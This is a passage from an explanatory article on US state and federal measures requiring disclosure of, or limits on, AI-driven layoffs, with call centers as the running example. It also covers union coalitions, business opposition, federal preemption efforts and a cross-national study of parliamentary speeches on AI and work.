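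California's existing notice law covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at workplaces with at least 75 employees. Commonwealth Bank's plan to cut 45 customer service jobs would have fallen below the 50-person minimum.

The rule on hiring mattered most for call centers, but even the proposed version covered only a permanent end to hiring for an occupation, caused entirely by AI. It excluded overall reductions in positions, so a center that lost 150 agents a year and hired 30 would not have had to report anything under the rule.

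### New York's annual reports

New York's legislature passed a broader measure in June 2026. The AI Labor Information Act would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded companies of any size, to report annual estimates of how many employees AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of it, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The labor department would publish the results by industry, region and business size, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

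Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and no decision had been reported by early December. If she signs it, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027.

The act would count jobs lost through attrition, which California's law does not. It might still miss many call-center jobs because it covers only the effect of a company's AI on that company's own employees. Klarna's software mostly displaced agents who worked for contractors, so Klarna might have few displaced employees to report, and the contractors could say their own use of AI had displaced nobody.

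Critics of the bill doubt that employers can produce reliable numbers. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors technology adoption, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them. He made an exception for "clear cases such as replacing customer support agents with chatbots."

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warned that inconsistent estimates could lead legislators to the wrong conclusions. He suggested getting data from AI companies instead. Their records might show what customers use AI for, but not which workers those customers stopped employing.

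### The closest copy of the call-center laws

Another New York bill from 2026, the "automation displacement protection act," copies the call-center approach more closely. It would apply if AI eliminated positions or hours equal to a quarter of an employer's total working time within a year. Affected employees would get a 90-day transition with continued employment or equivalent pay, or a place in a retraining program.

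| Measure | Trigger | Timing | Possible penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York call-center law | Moving a center, or over 30% of its employees, abroad | 90 days before | Up to $10,000 a day; no state aid for 5 years | In force since 2020 |
| New York checkbox | Any layoff that requires notice | 90 days before | Unclear whether an answer is mandatory | In use since March 2025 |
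| California SB 951 | Large layoff, relocation or closure caused at least substantially by automation | 60 days before | Existing fine of up to $500 a day, and back pay | Takes effect July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Having over 50 employees, or publicly traded shares | Every March 1 | Up to $500 a day | Passed; awaiting governor |
| New York automation displacement bill | AI eliminates work equal to 25% of total hours in a year | Before employees are affected | Up to $10,000 a day if willful; no state aid for 5 years | Introduced |

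The last bill uses the same maximum fine and the same five-year loss of state aid as the call-center law. Legislators advanced the measures to collect information but not the one that would also make it expensive to replace people. Nevada legislators made a similar choice in 2019, when they dropped the repayment of subsidies from the state's call-center bill.

Connecticut's new AI law, in effect since October 2026, also requires employers to address AI in their layoff notices. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish a report on them. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would likewise make companies' reports public, but it would also cut off federal money to the companies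 on its list.

A House version of the Hawley-Warner bill followed in June 2026. Its sponsors are Democrats Steven Horsford of Nevada and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican James Moylan of Guam. As a territorial delegate, Moylan cannot vote on final passage, so the House version does not yet have a Republican sponsor who can.

### Dismissal by software

California's SB 947, signed on the same day as SB 951, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check the decision against other information. The employer must then tell the worker about the software and, on request, describe the data it used, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

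Newsom vetoed a different version of SB 947 in 2025. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). It could help a call-center agent whom software marks down for long calls, but it does not limit a manager who personally decides to replace the whole team with software.

### Nurses, professors and teachers

Many of the unions behind these measures represent workers whose jobs were never at risk of moving to India or the Philippines. A September 30 press release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the new state laws and the union that sponsored each. The nurses' union won a law that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. The California State University faculty union won a ban on replacing faculty with AI. A teachers' union won a rule requiring public school employees and contractors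 to be human.

Nurses and teachers mostly have to work where their patients and pupils are, so offshoring threatened them far less than it threatened phone agents. AI has given them a reason to join a campaign that call-center workers started mostly alone.

They also won stronger protection. The faculty law forbids replacement, while the customer service law that CWA sponsored only gives callers a way to reach a person. This is probably partly because the state controls public universities and schools and already licenses nurses. Phone agents mostly work for private companies and need no license, so they lack an equally easy legal route to protection.

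The wider labor movement supports the reporting laws. The state federation sponsored SB 951 and co-sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters. In New York, the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of unions, joined CWA and the Teamsters in urging Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act. General consumer organizations have again been much less visible, perhaps because layoff notices don't directly benefit customers.

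### Where the supporters agree and split

The coalition agrees most easily on gathering information. Hawley said the public needed an accurate understanding of AI's effect on the workforce, and Jacobs, a Democrat, said much the same about her own bill. They can cooperate on disclosure without deciding what to do if the data show heavy job losses.

Most Republicans in California have not joined the coalition. The Senate passed SB 951 by 28 votes to 9, and the Assembly passed it by 56 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). In three earlier committee votes, every "no" came from a Republican and every "yes" from a Democrat, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 951* (2026). In New York, the sponsors say their bill had support from both parties. Neither state matched the unanimous vote by which North Carolina's Senate passed its anti-offshoring bill in 2004.

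Supporters also disagree about taxes. An earlier version of New York's reporting bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Michelle Hinchey, told National Law Review that she removed the tax because people kept asking where the money would go and "we didn't have a clean enough answer." In the US Senate, Democrat Mark Kelly would charge AI companies, while Republican Bernie Moreno would tax payments to foreign contractors.

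Foreign labor remains the most sensitive subject. Republicans who want to protect call-center jobs have been willing to regulate how agents abroad speak, which CWA has called xenophobic. A bill about software avoids this dispute because no one has to take a position on foreign workers or immigration. That makes cooperation easier but may remove much of the anger that gave the offshoring campaign its bipartisan appeal.

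A smaller group on the left wants to limit AI itself. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers. The sponsors of the state laws are more cautious about restricting AI. Hinchey has said there are "important, beneficial ways" to use it, and Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote SB 951, said innovation and worker protection could advance together.

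The unions say polls show support across the political spectrum for limits on AI at work. That is plausible, since most people in Ladreit's experiment wanted limits on replacing workers with machines. But voters may like the policies without caring enough to choose a candidate based on them.

### The opponents

Business groups opposed California's reporting law much as they had opposed the customer service law. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 951 and SB 947, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Many public employers also opposed an earlier draft of SB 951 unless legislators amended it. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat California's bills on AI at work.

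Technology companies have had some success with constitutional arguments. On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI services to warn users that the answers may be wrong. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it, warning that it might be unconstitutional (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul also said it might violate free-speech protections.

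Opponents also gave Arnold Schwarzenegger a constitutional reason for his 2004 vetoes, although it concerned foreign trade. Hochul's veto does not show what she will do with the AI Labor Information Act, because a report to a labor department is less likely to raise free-speech problems than a warning on everything a chatbot writes.

In defending offshoring, Dell and IBM argued for their freedom to buy cheaper labor, and the companies that gained most directly from the work were often Indian. In 2004 the defenders of offshoring relied mostly on trade associations and think tanks. AI's main suppliers, by contrast, are American companies with money to spend on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million.

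Opponents of offshoring could appeal to the national interest by accusing companies of helping foreign countries at America's expense. Now AI companies and their allies make that appeal against regulation, arguing that it would help China. Their argument is strongest against rules on developing powerful models. It is weak against requiring notice of layoffs, because giving notice does not stop a company from using AI and costs little compared with the wages the company expects to save.

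### Washington and the states

Some of AI's defenders want the federal government to override state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in its competition with China. Hawley opposed the ban, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It singled out laws that force AI companies, or businesses using AI, to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. An employer could try to challenge a layoff-reporting law on the same First Amendment grounds. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and several states already require employers to explain mass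 layoffs.

California and Connecticut passed their laws after the order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said states could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C." On September 29, 2026, the day before Newsom signed SB 951, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and promoted "self-regulation," according to Shuler.

State laws about AI layoffs largely avoid the foreign-commerce objections that opponents raised to the state bills of 2004. The new threat is that Congress could override these laws. The 99-to-1 vote suggests that this would be hard without offering something in return, such as national protections for workers.

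### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The American coalition looks unusual in international comparison. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Juliana Chueri, a political scientist, and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They used dictionaries in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then used a language model to identify 5,317 that connected AI to work.

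The model also recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat to work or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. It did not have access to the speaker's type of party. Its coding of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a person's on 98 percent of 538 speeches and 86 percent of 190 deliberately difficult speeches.

Speeches about AI rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of them that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent. Even in early 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred was about AI and work.

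Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent involved investing in AI or helping people and companies adopt it. Regulation and restriction accounted for 22 percent and training for 21 percent. Compensation, which includes unemployment benefits and shorter working hours, accounted for 2 percent.

| Type of party | How speakers usually described AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
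| Radical left | Threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulate or restrict |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulating and promoting |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Promote and invest |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | Opportunity, in 80 to 86% of speeches | Promote and invest |

Radical-right politicians described AI much as mainstream conservatives did, even though earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these politicians are more comfortable talking about national competition than workers' rights. On this evidence, Hawley is an exception among nationalist politicians. The finding also fits the experiments in which offshoring increased the appeal of radical leaders and automation did not.

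Governing parties were more favorable to AI than opposition parties of the same type. The study cannot show that being in office changes politicians' views, but Newsom and Hochul have both moved more cautiously than their legislatures.

The regulation category also covers more than job protection. Copyright and the protection of creative work made up 36 percent of it, safeguards against displacement 27 percent, and rules on how software manages workers, the subject of SB 947, 13 percent.

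The study probably misses much of the American conflict. It used debates in lower houses, so it left out the Senate, where Hawley, Warner and Sanders sit, and it did not cover the state legislatures that passed the laws. Speeches in the US House leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity. The gap between Washington and the states is consistent with the legislative record, but the study did not measure it.

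### Is AI another trade shock?

In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), the trade economist Richard Baldwin predicted that AI would take over some office tasks while "telemigrants," people working remotely from poorer countries, competed for others. He expected office workers to join factory workers, who had already lost jobs to trade and robots, in a backlash against both AI and offshoring.

Call centers such as the Bank of Queensland's are the best example of the combination Baldwin described, and the Keep Call Centers in America Act addresses both offshoring and AI in one bill. The backlash has been less unified than he predicted. Americans and Canadians in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues were at least as favorable to generative AI as to offshoring, and the FCC's plan to bring call centers back does not restrict AI.

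People who compare AI with trade also tend to assume that the shock comes first and politics follows, as it did when Congress offered aid to workers who had already lost their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg object that research on automation has relied too heavily on this sequence. Companies and governments are still deciding how to use AI, so politicians can influence who loses, and in the speeches they argue about adoption far more than compensation. The objection applies less well to American customer service, where employers have already cut many jobs.

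The trade comparison also suggests that compensation can reduce voter backlash. Margalit found that presidents lost fewer votes over trade layoffs where more of the affected workers qualified for aid. But Jacobs reviews research on automation in which displaced workers moved toward populist parties even in countries with generous benefits. He argues that a job also provides purpose, company and standing, which a payment cannot replace. In his survey, people who valued their work for those reasons were spread evenly across income groups and between office and manual jobs.

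That explanation would apply to trade layoffs too, since workers lose the same things when a factory closes. Margalit's result and the automation research may differ because they cover different countries and measure different votes. Jacobs also found that workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a somewhat smaller guaranteed income to leave their jobs. Some of them may value the job less because they expect to lose it. In that case, compensation would cost less, but their accepting it would not show that they considered it fair.
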